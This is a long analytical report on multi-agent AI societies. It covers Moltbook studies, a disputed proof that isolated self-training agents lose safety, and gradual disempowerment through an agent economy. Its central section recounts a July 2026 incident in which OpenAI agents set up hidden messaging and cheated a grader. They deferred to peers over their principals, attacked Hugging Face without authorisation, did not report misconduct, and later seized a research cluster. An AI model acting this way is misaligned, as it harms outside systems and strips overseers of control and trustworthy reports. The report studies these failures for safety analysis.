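Agents on Moltbook rarely hold conversations. In Li's data, they returned one another's comments about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in human networks. 86% of first contacts happened because a new post appeared in an agent's feed. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) concludes that the site is either a "thin simulacrum" of human behaviour or social in some very different way.

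A shared feed and a few busy scripts could produce many of these patterns without the agents agreeing on anything. None of the studies shows agents making a rule that others then followed, as the five agents around Rehm's lake did. Despite its size, Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of self-organisation in this report's sense.

### The self-evolution trilemma

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, see the site as an early example of a deeper problem. (This Li is not the one who wrote *The Moltbook Illusion*.) They claim that no society of agents can combine three properties:

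- continuous self-evolution, in which agents keep learning from their own interactions
- complete isolation from human feedback and other outside correction
- safety invariance, which means that the agents stay as safe as they were at the start.

Developers might want all three, because agents that needed no human teachers might improve beyond what people could teach them.

The proof begins with an imaginary standard, π* (pronounced "pi star"). It gives every possible text the probability with which an ideally safe system would write it. P_t gives the probabilities for the actual society after t rounds of learning. The distance between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly one set of probabilities matches another:

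D(π* ‖ P_t) = sum over all texts z of π*(z) × log(π*(z) / P_t(z))

Suppose a dangerous request can receive only two replies, refusal or help, and the standard is to refuse 99% of the time. If the society also refuses 99% of the time, the divergence is 0. If it refuses 70% of the time, the divergence is 0.31 (using natural logarithms), and at 50% it is 0.64.

Next comes the isolation condition. Θ_t stands for the state of all the agents' models after round t. The society is isolated if, for anyone who knows Θ_t, knowing the standard as well would not help to predict the next state:

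P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t, π*) = P(Θ_{t+1} | Θ_t)

People may train the agents before the start, but nobody corrects them afterwards. A general theorem called the data processing inequality then gives

I(π*; Θ_{t+1}) ≤ I(π*; Θ_t)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. For the same reason, a photocopy of a photocopy can't show more of the original than the first copy did.

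### How rare behaviour could disappear

The inequality says only that information about the standard can't increase. To argue that safety actually declines, Wang and colleagues turn to sampling. In each round the agents write N texts and train on them. If a behaviour has probability p, the chance that it appears in none of the texts is (1 − p)^N. For a probability of 0.001 and 1,000 texts, this is

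0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of the time, the training data contains no example of the behaviour. If the behaviour's probability stayed the same, there would be about a 99% chance that at least one round in ten had no example.

Wang and colleagues then assume that when neither the behaviour nor anything similar appears, its expected probability falls by at least some fixed fraction, apart from a small remainder. If the fraction is 10% and the remainder is negligible, the probability drops from 0.001 to 0.0009, and the chance of another gap rises to 41%. The lost probability goes to unsafe texts or to other safe ones, and the divergence grows either way.

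This could happen in practice. Agents that teach one another mathematics are unlikely to ask how to build a weapon, so their training data may contain no refusals.

### Tests on two closed systems

Wang and colleagues ran two small systems for 20 rounds each, using Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. In one, a questioner agent set problems for a solver agent, and the researchers used the results to update both models. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. After each round, the researchers measured how the agents responded to 50 harmful requests under an automated attack, and how truthfully they answered 817 questions.

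In the questioner–solver system, the average harm score rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, the attack succeeded more often and truthfulness fell. In the memory system, resistance to the attack declined more slowly but truthfulness fell faster.

The harm score was already 3.6 at the start, so these agents had little resistance left to lose. The test is evidence that repeated self-training can weaken safety, but without a comparison group that received human feedback or trained on human data, it can't show that isolation was the cause. Earlier research has found that ordinary training on harmless data can also weaken safety.

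### Problems with the proof

The inequality contains "less than or equal to", so it holds even if nothing is lost. Agents could get better at chess forever while retaining everything they had learned about safety. Mutual information also doesn't measure how safely the agents behave. A model that helped exactly where the original refused would have just as much mutual information with the standard. And if the standard is a single fixed distribution, as the definition suggests, the mutual information is zero in every round and the inequality becomes 0 ≤ 0.

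The proof therefore depends on the sampling argument, which in turn depends on the assumption about similar behaviour. Language models generalise, so a model that practises refusing one kind of request may go on refusing others that it never sees in training. Wang and colleagues do not say how similar two behaviours must be for one to maintain the other. If any refusal helps to maintain all refusals, gaps will be rare. Increasing the sample from 1,000 texts to 5,000 also reduces the chance of missing the behaviour from 37% to 0.7%. In the formal result, Wang and colleagues write only of "decay pressure" and of what "typically" happens, which is much weaker than the impossibility they claim in the abstract.

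The standard is also unspecified, and the distance from it measures more than safety. In the example with two replies, a society that refused every dangerous request would be infinitely far from a standard that refuses 99% of them. Agents that wrote only safe texts but became repetitive would also count as less safe.

Wang and colleagues also compare safety to physical order, which decays in a closed system according to the second law of thermodynamics, but their proof doesn't use this law. The comparison is also inconsistent. They describe safety as a state of low entropy (roughly, low disorder), yet they treat an agent that keeps repeating one stock sentence as a failure, even though such text has very low entropy.

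Moltbook adds little support for the claim. Wang and colleagues call it a closed community and describe six episodes from it, but owners prompt their agents and the site does not retrain the agents' models. Agents can behave differently around other agents without retraining, as Kade did in Emergence World, but the proof does not cover that kind of change. One of the six episodes is the spread of Crustafarianism, which Li traced to an irregular account. Another is a call for AI autonomy from WinWard, one of the four accounts that had flooded the site with comments. In a third, an agent published an access key, and others warned against using it and advised replacing it. Wang and colleagues class this as collusion because agents also joked along in the replies, but Manik and Wang might well have counted the warnings as norm enforcement.

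### Whether safety can survive self-training

The evidence that self-training often weakens safety is stronger than the proof that it must. In *SEABench* (2026), 514 test cases caused safety failures only in agents that had changed themselves, and 242 only in agents that had not. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) finds that even memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe, because they describe how to carry out actions and can lead the agent to act when it should not. For example, lighting a flame is harmless in some household tasks but dangerous in others.

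*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (Liu, Fu and Ho, 2026) tested whether developers can prevent the decline. Three small models trained for 500 steps, mostly to improve their mathematical reasoning. Without protection, the share of harmful requests they refused fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. In another version, the researchers identified the internal features that caused refusals, less than 2% of the total, and penalised changes to them during training. The refusal rate stayed above 95%, and the models improved about as much as the unprotected ones.

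People supplied the harmful requests used to find these features, but once training began, the method needed only comparisons with the original model. The result counts against the claim that decline is inevitable without fresh human input. It is not a complete counterexample, because Liu and colleagues measured only refusals and tested single models rather than societies. Their longest test lasted 5,000 steps, so they could have missed a slower decline. Protection may also make models too cautious, since strong penalties increased refusals of harmless requests.

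Wang and colleagues propose four remedies of their own but test none of them:

- A verifier, using fixed rules or human reviewers, removes unsafe texts before the agents train on them.
- Developers regularly compare the agents with the original model and restore an earlier version if they have drifted too far.
- More random output or fresh data from outside keeps the agents' texts varied.
- The agents delete old or unsafe memories, or the developers slightly weaken what the models have learned.

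Human reviewers and fresh data would end the society's isolation, but fixed rules and a saved copy of the original model would not necessarily do so, because people can set up both in advance. If either worked well enough, a society could have all three properties, although frequently restoring an earlier version would limit how much the agents improved. More randomness and forgetting look less promising because they add no information about what is safe, and weakening everything a model has learned would also weaken its safety training.

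Later surveys leave open what Wang and colleagues present as settled. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, describe how useful changes could gradually undermine safety, but do not claim that usefulness and safety must conflict. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) lists as an open problem which safety properties can survive repeated updates, and under what assumptions. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) finds that safety has declined under every kind of self-modification it examines. In one agent that works through a computer screen, the rate of unsafe task completion rose from 39.5% to 55.3%. But the survey says that whether a loop without human input can stay safe "remains open".

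The inequality implies that a closed society can't learn more about what people value than it knew at the start, and none of the internal remedies can change this. A saved copy of the original model can preserve what people had taught it, but if the agents later invent a technology that nobody had considered, the copy can only guess what people would think of it.

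## How 1,200 OpenAI agents organised themselves in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had meant to work alone found a way to communicate, cheated on a cybersecurity test and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, accepted a leader and split into project teams. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, but nobody had designed this organisation or knew it existed. Moltbook's agents, by contrast, had joined a forum that people set up for them.

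### From a call for help to a hierarchy

OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents separate tasks on 7 July. The next day, one that called itself PHASEONE10841 got stuck and posted on a message board asking for ideas. *NO CONSUMER SEEK IDEA* (Policy Tensor, 2026) describes how agents with identical tasks soon formed teams with their "exact duplicates", and how the board filled with ways to cheat.

About ten hours after the first message, another agent running on the same model found the board. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, the founder was running short of computing budget and handed its work to the new agent, which had more. The new agent proposed delegating work instead of owning all of it, and was soon coordinating hundreds of agents in three projects, all meant to hide the cheating from the test's grader. Lin's system at Cursor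 also ended up with a leader that only delegates, but engineers had to design that role.

The successor was practically identical to many of the agents it led. Policy Tensor argues that the group's history explains why it became leader, because work already on the board gave each newcomer a different starting point. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms*, which counts several leaders rather than one, similarly concludes that leaders emerged almost entirely from the information they found and shared. If so, an overseer can't predict which agents will lead by testing the model beforehand, and has to monitor their messages instead.

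### Commands that other agents obeyed

The agents developed shared commands, including HOLD, STOP and VETO, and created identity badges when impersonators appeared. Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack Hugging Face* quotes OpenAI describing a structured protocol for sorting messages, sharing tools and resolving conflicts between agents' actions.

These commands affected what agents did. When one agent proposed contacting a real person, another vetoed the idea as "social engineering", which means manipulating people to gain access, and the first agent obeyed. In an essay written with AI assistance, Rao describes an agent that knew attacking Hugging Face would be unauthorised. But when another agent posted GO with a deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and went ahead. Neither the veto nor the GO came from anyone entitled to give permission.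 The agents' deference to one another prevented one harmful act and enabled another, so it can't serve as a safeguard.

### Giving up a chance to pass

The agents quickly found a general way to produce correct answers. But they expected the grader to check how they got those answers, and they called any agent that had already seen an illicit answer "poisoned". The leader recruited poisoned agents, and others with little budget left, for experiments that could ruin those agents' own results but might teach the group something.

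In many of these sacrifices, the agents may have believed they had little to lose. One agent reasoned that sacrifice was rational because its prospects were "already near zero". Dwarkesh Podcast describes a case that is harder to explain this way, in which an agent hesitated to throw away its remaining budget but went ahead because the result would be valuable to many others.

The check they feared did not exist. OpenAI's grader checked only whether the answer was right, so agents that had the right answer could have submitted it and passed. Some of the experiments were attempts to learn how the grader worked, but the group still spent days on an imagined problem. The agents organised competently around a mistaken belief, as the AI Village's agents did with their hallucinated document.

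### Why nobody told a person

Axios reports that investigators found only a handful of agents that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. One considered reporting exposed access credentials but decided, "That's not my task." A few others refused to take part in the misconduct, according to Gizmodo, but did not report it. OpenAI learned of the attack only after Hugging Face described it publicly on 16 July, and later discovered that its own agents were responsible.

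The 1,200 agents' failure to report misconduct is weaker evidence about the model in general than it seems. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Agents more inclined to report misconduct may never have seen any. This should give overseers little comfort, because groups that recruit only rule-breakers are the ones that most need an informer.

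### A swarm, a tribe or trained copies

The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective". Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* argues that "swarm" fits because most of the agents were clones working together.

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the agents were a tribe. Ants and birds in a swarm react to their neighbours without a leader or a shared script. Human groups also have culture, which Morris traces to three instincts. People copy their peers, which creates norms. They emulate those with prestige, which creates shared ideals and a willingness to make sacrifices. They also preserve the ways of the past, which creates institutions. Morris sees all three instincts in the agents' commands, sacrifices and identity badges.

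"Tribe" fits the leadership and division of labour better than "swarm". But Morris also says this behaviour emerged spontaneously, which overlooks the training. OpenAI's Noam Brown has explained that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message one another and encourages them to achieve goals together. The agents may also have taken their vocabulary from human writing, just as the agents in Project Sid may have taken jobs such as guard and farmer from it. Following a leader's assignments does not show that the agents admired the leader.

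Social Europe more cautiously describes this as "organisation without consciousness". Agents can act, communicate and build on one another's results without any shared identity or inner life. Inspecting one model may therefore reveal as little about the group as inspecting one bank reveals about a financial crisis. This description is the safest because it assumes the least, but it does not explain why agents put the group ahead of their own tasks.

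Training could explain that. Suppose a company rewards each of five agents for the group's total score. One agent has a 10% chance of solving its task, but by giving that up it can raise the chances of the other four by 5 percentage points each. The expected change in the total is

4 × 0.05 − 0.10 = +0.10

so this training would favour the sacrifice. Training that rewarded each agent only for its own answer would not. Whether OpenAI rewarded agents in this way is not public. Anderson finds public evidence only of subagent training, in which a model learns to carry out work for an agent in charge, and reports that OpenAI thinks this helped to make the agents defer to one another. Policy Tensor objects that nobody trained them to follow a self-appointed leader. But an agent that has learned to accept assignments from a coordinator might accept them from any agent that sounds like one.

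Being copies of one model is probably not enough to make agents cooperate. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that models differed drastically in how they responded to being told how similar another agent was to them. In an Anthropic experiment that Anderson describes, Claude agents with conflicting goals tried to shut one another down. The best explanation of the cooperation is therefore that the agents had similar goals and a trained habit of working together, though the history of the board better explains which of them led.

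### What would separate the readings

The agents' written reasoning, including words such as "sacrifice" and "permadeath", is weak evidence of their motives. Newport warns in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* that models sometimes invent plausible reasons unrelated to how they reached an answer, and that they may be repeating science-fiction tropes. Rao agrees that the text isn't a transcript of the underlying computation, but points out that it can still affect what happens next, as the GO message did.

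Experiments that change one condition at a time would be more informative. The readings predict different results:

| Change | Swarm | Tribe | Copies trained to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the leader | Little effect | Work falters until another agent gains prestige | Another copy takes over if it has the leader's notes |
| Use a similar model without multi-agent training | Little effect | Norms and leaders still emerge | Much less delegation and sacrifice |
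| Make an established rule useless | Agents drop it when their neighbours do | Agents keep it as a tradition | Agents drop it once it stops helping |

"Organisation without consciousness" is compatible with every result in the table. The second test would be the most useful, but outsiders can't run it because OpenAI has not released the main model. Rao suggests several other tests, such as removing social words from the messages while keeping the facts, or changing whether agents believe that the others are copies of themselves. The simplest is to fix the security failures, then give many agents difficult separate tasks and a safe place to share notes. If they organised themselves again, poor security would not explain why they formed a group, though it would still explain how they got out.

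### Peer pressure in Workerville

Agents justified the attack partly by noting that their peers were doing it, a part of the incident that already has some experimental support. In *Workerville*, Luo, Mao et al. (2026) tested how such pressure affects a single agent. They gave six models 210 workplace tasks, each under 16 combinations of supervisor, colleagues and memories. The agent's colleagues could warn against risky shortcuts, say nothing about them or encourage them.

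Replacing protective colleagues with harmful ones raised the share of runs with unsafe behaviour by 39.8 percentage points. Destructive actions rose by 47.5 points and unauthorised disclosures by 21.4, and all six models changed in the same direction. Disclosures rose from 16.5% with no bad influence to 60.1% with two, but fell to 50.3% when the supervisor, colleagues and memories were all bad. Adding good colleagues under a bad supervisor lowered the overall rate of unsafe behaviour by only 5.8 points, and only three of the six models improved.

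Workerville therefore reproduces the peer pressure but not the self-organisation. Luo and colleagues scripted the roles and the influences on the worker, and only the worker could use tools. No leader could emerge, and no agent could divide up the work or give up its own chances for a group. The harmful colleagues urged the worker to break rules, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent would do after only seeing others break them.

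### Whether people lost control

For several days, nobody corrected or redirected the group. OpenAI could switch agents off, but it didn't know there was a reason to. On 12 July many of the agents stopped almost simultaneously. Nobody is known to have stopped them deliberately, and according to Dwarkesh Podcast, the outside investigators could not establish why it happened. Earlier that month, OpenAI had wiped a previous message board while repairing a fault, without realising that agents were using it to communicate, and the agents later built another.

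By this report's definition, that was a temporary loss of control. It differs from the gradual handover of work to AI because nobody at OpenAI had chosen to delegate anything to the group. It mostly shows how weak controls fail. OpenAI had relaxed the models' usual safeguards for the test and switched off some monitoring. The security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, whose criticism Rao summarises, argues that calling agents "rogue" obscures badly specified objectives and poorly secured systems. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told Gizmodo that people focus too much on the agents' abilities and too little on the failure to control them.

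The group's aims were also narrow. Anderson notes that it stayed focused on passing the test, and Rao finds no evidence that it invented a goal of its own. The group did things that its members probably could not have done alone, but it pursued a goal most of them already had. It is therefore only a partial example of the emergent agency that Hammond and colleagues looked for in 2025.

The incident also doesn't show how often agents would organise like this in ordinary work. It took place in one test, whose designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible. An agent that cannot succeed honestly has more reason to seek help with cheating. The behaviour isn't unique to that test, though. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts by a separate group of apparent OpenAI agents that shared answers during a web research task.

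The independent investigation by Redwood and the AI evaluator METR covered only 7 to 13 July. Dwarkesh Podcast reports that agents running on a newer model then found the old board and took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, and that no outsider has investigated this takeover. The published account may therefore understate how serious the incident was.

This account may also overstate how well the agents worked together. The investigators had six days and more material than they could read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Rao reports their warning that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying, which may have made the coordination seem more impressive than it was. This problem matters more for claims about motives and teamwork than for message counts. It also supports Anderson's recommendation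 that companies monitor agents with a different model, ideally from another family, because a monitor that shares the agents' assumptions may accept their excuses.

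## The argument that people could lose control gradually to an economy of agents

OpenAI lost control of its agents for a few days in July 2026 because of weak security. Some researchers worry that people could lose control more slowly, as companies and governments give AI systems one job after another, each time for good reasons, until people can no longer take the jobs back. Nothing like this has happened yet, so their case consists of stories, arguments and simple models.

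### The production web

The AI researcher Andrew Critch told one such story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It begins with software that helps managers run their companies and soon proves able to do most of their work, including settling disputes between staff. Companies that adopt it make deals faster, and the others fall behind. The most automated companies, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Within a few years, software and robots replace nearly all of their workers, who leave with generous payoffs.

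At first people do well, because goods become very cheap. But the companies find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, so regulators can no longer trace their transactions. Lawsuits fail, because courts judge competition cases mainly by whether consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies are no longer serving them, they depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people need and machines don't, and humanity dies out.

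Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate themselves and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules too. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. It doesn't matter who walks in front, and if one person wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. In the story, competition keeps companies and AI systems moving toward the same outcome, so fixing one of them would not change it. Critch therefore wants to reduce the competitive pressure as well as improve the agents.

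The story is weak on why the companies stop serving their owners. If each company's AI did what the shareholders wanted, it would pay them dividends and tell them that the drinking water was running out. A defender of the story can answer that the owners stop asking. Suppose one company's AI meets its board every week, while a rival's AI meets its board once a year and closes deals faster. The first board cuts its meetings too, even if its AI warns that fewer meetings will lead to more decisions the board dislikes. Every board might prefer that all of them met weekly, but a board that did so alone would fall behind its rivals, and competition law may stop the boards from agreeing to do so together. This explains how owners could lose touch with their companies better than it explains why they would ignore a water shortage that threatened their own lives.

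### Gradual disempowerment, premise by premise

Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, turn this kind of story into a general argument:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them directly, by voting and by choosing what to buy. They also influence them indirectly, because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials.
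3. AI that does this work better or more cheaply removes the need for people. It also weakens their direct influence, since people without wages have less to spend.
4. Institutions then drift towards whatever else rewards them, such as growth for its own sake.
5. Drift in one area weakens the checks on the others. Rich companies can lobby for laws that make them richer, for example.
6. People eventually lose any real influence over their future, possibly for good.

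The argument does not require any AI system to seek power. Culture is a less obvious example of the second premise. A belief system that led its followers to stop working or eating would have died out with them, so human cultures have had to keep people alive and productive. A culture that AI systems produced and passed on would not have to do so.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

Suppose a government raises $100 billion a year, of which $80 billion comes from workers, $10 billion from AI companies and $10 billion from elsewhere. During heatwaves there isn't enough electricity for both homes and data centres. A law that puts homes first would keep people well enough to work and raise the revenue from workers by 1%, but it would lower the revenue from AI companies by 2%. The effect on the budget, in billions of dollars, is

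0.01 × 80 − 0.02 × 10 = +0.6

Now suppose that AI has taken over most work, so workers pay $10 billion and AI companies pay $80 billion. The same law has the opposite effect:

0.01 × 10 − 0.02 × 80 = −1.5

The law does people as much good as before, but it now costs the government $1.5 billion a year. Voters can still demand it, but the AI companies' threat to move abroad puts more pressure on the government than it did, and a strike puts much less. If voters get their news from the same companies' AI systems, they may also hear more about the law's cost than about its benefits.

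*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such governments to rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil and so have less reason to look after their citizens. But Kuwait and Qatar spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little say in government, so people in a state of this kind may be comfortable without having much power. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, which suggests that strong institutions can survive if they exist before the money arrives. The paper argues that governments should tax AI use early, while they still have a reason to listen to the public. The tax would share out the gains from AI but would not make people's work necessary again.

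Governments could probably collect a tax on AI. In the model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), higher tax rates on AI raised more revenue, even when the supply of AI shrank in response. That response lowered revenue by roughly 5 to 25% and cut output to about 78% of its untaxed level. The same model gives some reason to doubt the third premise. Labour's share of income fell during automation and then recovered to between about 40% and 67%, depending on how many new tasks people found to do. At the upper end, workers would still be a major source of tax revenue.

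### A sandbox for the agent economy

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, ask whether people could design an economy of agents instead of waiting for one to form. They use "sandbox economy" for a set of linked markets in which agents trade with one another, and they describe it along two dimensions. The first is whether the economy is emergent, growing out of many people's separate use of agents, or intentional, built for a purpose. The second is whether it is permeable, meaning that it and the human economy affect each other, or impermeable, meaning that it is sealed off.

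A university might let agents trade electricity between campus buildings, using credits that nobody can exchange for money. That economy would be intentional and nearly impermeable. Personal assistants that pay for hotels from their owners' bank accounts form an emergent, permeable economy, in effect joining the existing one. Tomašev and colleagues expect this second kind of economy to develop by default.

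The main danger of permeability is that a crisis among agents could spread to the human economy. Automated trading programs are thought to have set off the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices, and agents that negotiate about everything could cause similar trouble in other markets. Sealing agents off completely would make them useless, since people want them to buy real things, such as hotel rooms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a partial barrier, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money.

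They would also use this currency to make the economy fairer. If every user's agent received the same amount, two assistants that wanted the same hotel room could bid for it. The winner could pay the other, which could spend the money on something its owner cared about more. The result would pass what the philosopher Ronald Dworkin called the envy test if no user preferred another's purchases and leftover money to their own. But a more capable agent may still bid more cleverly, and people without agents would be left out. Equal allowances would give people some economic influence even if nobody needed their work, but only for as long as the institution paying them chose to continue.

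A "mission economy" would pay agents for progress on a public goal, such as reducing plastic pollution, but agents may find ways to earn the reward without serving the goal. To help establish trust, a marketplace could sign a digital record of an agent's completed deals, and regulators could cancel the credentials of agents that broke the rules. Checking that each account belongs to a different human would stop one person from claiming thousands of allowances.

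AI monitors would oversee the market and freeze suspicious transactions, a second automated layer would gather evidence, and people would judge only the hardest cases. This kind of system may be unavoidable, because people can't review thousands of deals a second. But people would then depend on AI to find out what the AI economy was doing, which is the kind of dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. A separate currency also would not stop a company from replacing its staff with agents. Tomašev and colleagues consider job losses perhaps the greatest challenge of a permeable agent economy. They recommend training people to work with AI and strengthening the social safety net, but acknowledge that retraining has had limited success.

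### Whether well-behaved agents can compete

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten keep fishing and come home with full holds. Bariach and Law ask how many will turn back next time, and argue that careful AI agents could be outcompeted in the same way by agents with different values or none.

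Even a small advantage would let the careless boats catch up. If the ten of them earned enough to increase their number by 10% each season, while the number of careful boats stayed at 90, the two groups would be equal after about 23 seasons, without any careful captain changing their mind. A fine larger than the profit from the extra catch would remove the advantage, so the parable is an argument for enforcement rather than a prediction. Bariach and Law similarly want as much investment in the rules and incentives around agents as in training each family of models.

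The parable assumes that carelessness is profitable. Among real businesses it often isn't, because customers avoid companies that cheat them. But the whales were not customers, and competition gives companies little reason to avoid harming people outside the deal.

### Would ownership, warnings or history protect people?

People could lose their wages without losing power, because they would still own the companies. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between them might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax any surplus. Agents that fund themselves would make this argument less simple, but OpenLife's agents could not cover their costs.

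Legal ownership may not be enough to keep control, though. A shareholder whose AI manages everything may have little idea what the company is doing, and property rights might not survive such an upheaval. More importantly, most people own little capital. The critique accepts this and expects power to become concentrated in a small elite. It estimates that the disempowerment of everyone, despite well-aligned AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. These odds are only a guess, but the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. Wider ownership of companies would help against a small elite of owners but would do little if the owners themselves had lost control.

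Another objection in the critique is that the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would be unlikely to let themselves lose power if truthful AI assistants warned them. These leaders number only in the dozens and deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. They might even be right to hand many decisions to a well-aligned AI, since it could govern better than they do.

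But warnings only help people who want to hear them. The same critique describes a scenario with about 20 leading AI companies, where most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks. Those who insist on truthful AI use less of it, and their share of the economy shrinks. Agents may also be loyal to an institution instead of the public. In the tax example, an agent loyal to the finance ministry would advise against the electricity law. An agent that refused harmful work would achieve little if its employer could replace it with one that complied.

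Machines took over much farm and factory work without ending popular government. But those machines did narrow jobs, and displaced workers found other work where employers still needed them. Tomašev and colleagues describe agents as "flexible" capital that could automate mental work across many occupations at once. This history is therefore reassuring only if people keep finding new work, as they did in the more hopeful runs of the tax simulation.

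Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like Kulveit and colleagues' include only the feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. Resistance might begin well before the technology is ready, because people act on what they expect, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Leaving out resistance is a serious gap in the scenario. But its timing matters, because workers have more bargaining power while employers still need them.

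### Attempts to model and measure the loss

A slow loss of control would be easier to resist if people could measure it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, bases its measures on groups that can settle a decision whatever everyone else wants. These measures track how this power is distributed, how small such a group can be and who belongs to it.

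On a committee of five people that decides by majority, any three members can settle a vote, which makes ten possible groups of three. If AI systems take two of the seats, only one of the ten groups is entirely human. If they take a third seat, no group is entirely human, and the AI members can outvote the people. Moon and Boudreaux also consider committees that simply lose human members, and ones where people keep every vote but AI chooses the options. At the end point of their model, a single group decides everything. That group could be a few powerful people, so the model covers concentration of power as well as loss of control to AI.

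It is easier to count the positions people hold than to judge how much influence they have, since a board made up entirely of people may approve whatever its AI recommends. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that figures on how widely people use AI are no better a measure, because someone who has AI write all their code may have gained power by doing so. It suggests adding interviews with users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for patterns of disempowerment in real chatbot conversations. It expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with independent agents. If such teams won while their work reflected human values less and less, people could begin to lose control even though they still held the jobs.

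Economic models from 2026 differ on how gradual the process would be. In *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), firms that do best with a mix of people and machines reduce their human share smoothly. But if each firm is either all human or all machine, a small improvement in AI can eliminate the human firms at once, so a government that expected years of warning might get none.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a threshold below which agents use more capital and computing than they return in value to people. An economy could cross it because each company gains from running more agents, while everyone bears the losses when the agents' work goes unchecked. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) concludes that, in equilibrium, the most powerful agents bring no economic benefit to people or weaker agents. In standard trade theory, a weaker partner can still gain by specialising,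 so this result probably depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Neither paper shows that a real economy is near such a point.

### What companies and regulators can do now

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, offer companies a practical way to see how much control they have. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, prepared the report for the Australian government in August. It recommends no policies and leaves the choice of controls to each organisation, but it shows who is in a position to apply them:

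| Setting | Example | Who can apply controls |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation governs every agent | An insurer's internal system for processing claims | The organisation |
| Several organisations share rules | A marketplace where companies' agents trade | Each organisation, and whoever runs the shared rules |
| No central authority | Agents dealing with strangers on the open internet | Each organisation for its own agents, and otherwise only collective action |

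A company can stay out of a setting that it isn't ready to govern. Most of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted had been cautious as of mid-2026. They mainly used agents for internal work or gave them narrow tasks with customers, and few had deliberately connected agents across different parts of the business. The consultations covered only a selection of firms, but they suggest that an economy of agents was still at an early stage.

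Some familiar management practices can also be applied to agents. An insurer, for example, can have one agent approve a claim and another pay it, prevent a helper agent from having more permissions than the agent that created it, and make a named person accountable for each agent. But the threat of dismissal doesn't deter an agent, and a flaw in one agent's design can appear in every copy at the same time. Reid and colleagues therefore advise testing the whole system of agents before and during use.

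Regulators face a further problem if an organisation has no identifiable person in charge. In *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?*, Benedict (2025) proposes that AI-run organisations that trade or hold assets should keep publicly auditable records, and that regulators should be able to halt these organisations when they threaten a market. Moon and Boudreaux suggest considering a minimum level of human participation in decisions about critical infrastructure, military force and democratic government.

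They also recommend testing whether people could take decisions back from the agents, which addresses gradual disempowerment most directly. For example, if agents plan every lift repair in a block of flats, the manager could have a person plan one a year without them. Keeping up such skills costs money, so a company that does it voluntarily may be at the same disadvantage as the boats that turned back. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every company in the market to do it.

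## Whether an AI society could make its values permanent

People who have handed too much to AI systems may still be able to take it back, for example by relearning how to plan a lift repair. Lock-in, which would make an AI society's values permanent, would remove that option. The main argument that AI makes lock-in possible, from 2022, is about what a powerful government could build, not what is likely to happen. The evidence from real models is much more modest. In one experiment, groups of agents quickly agreed on a word, but a small minority could often make them change it.

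### Why human regimes end

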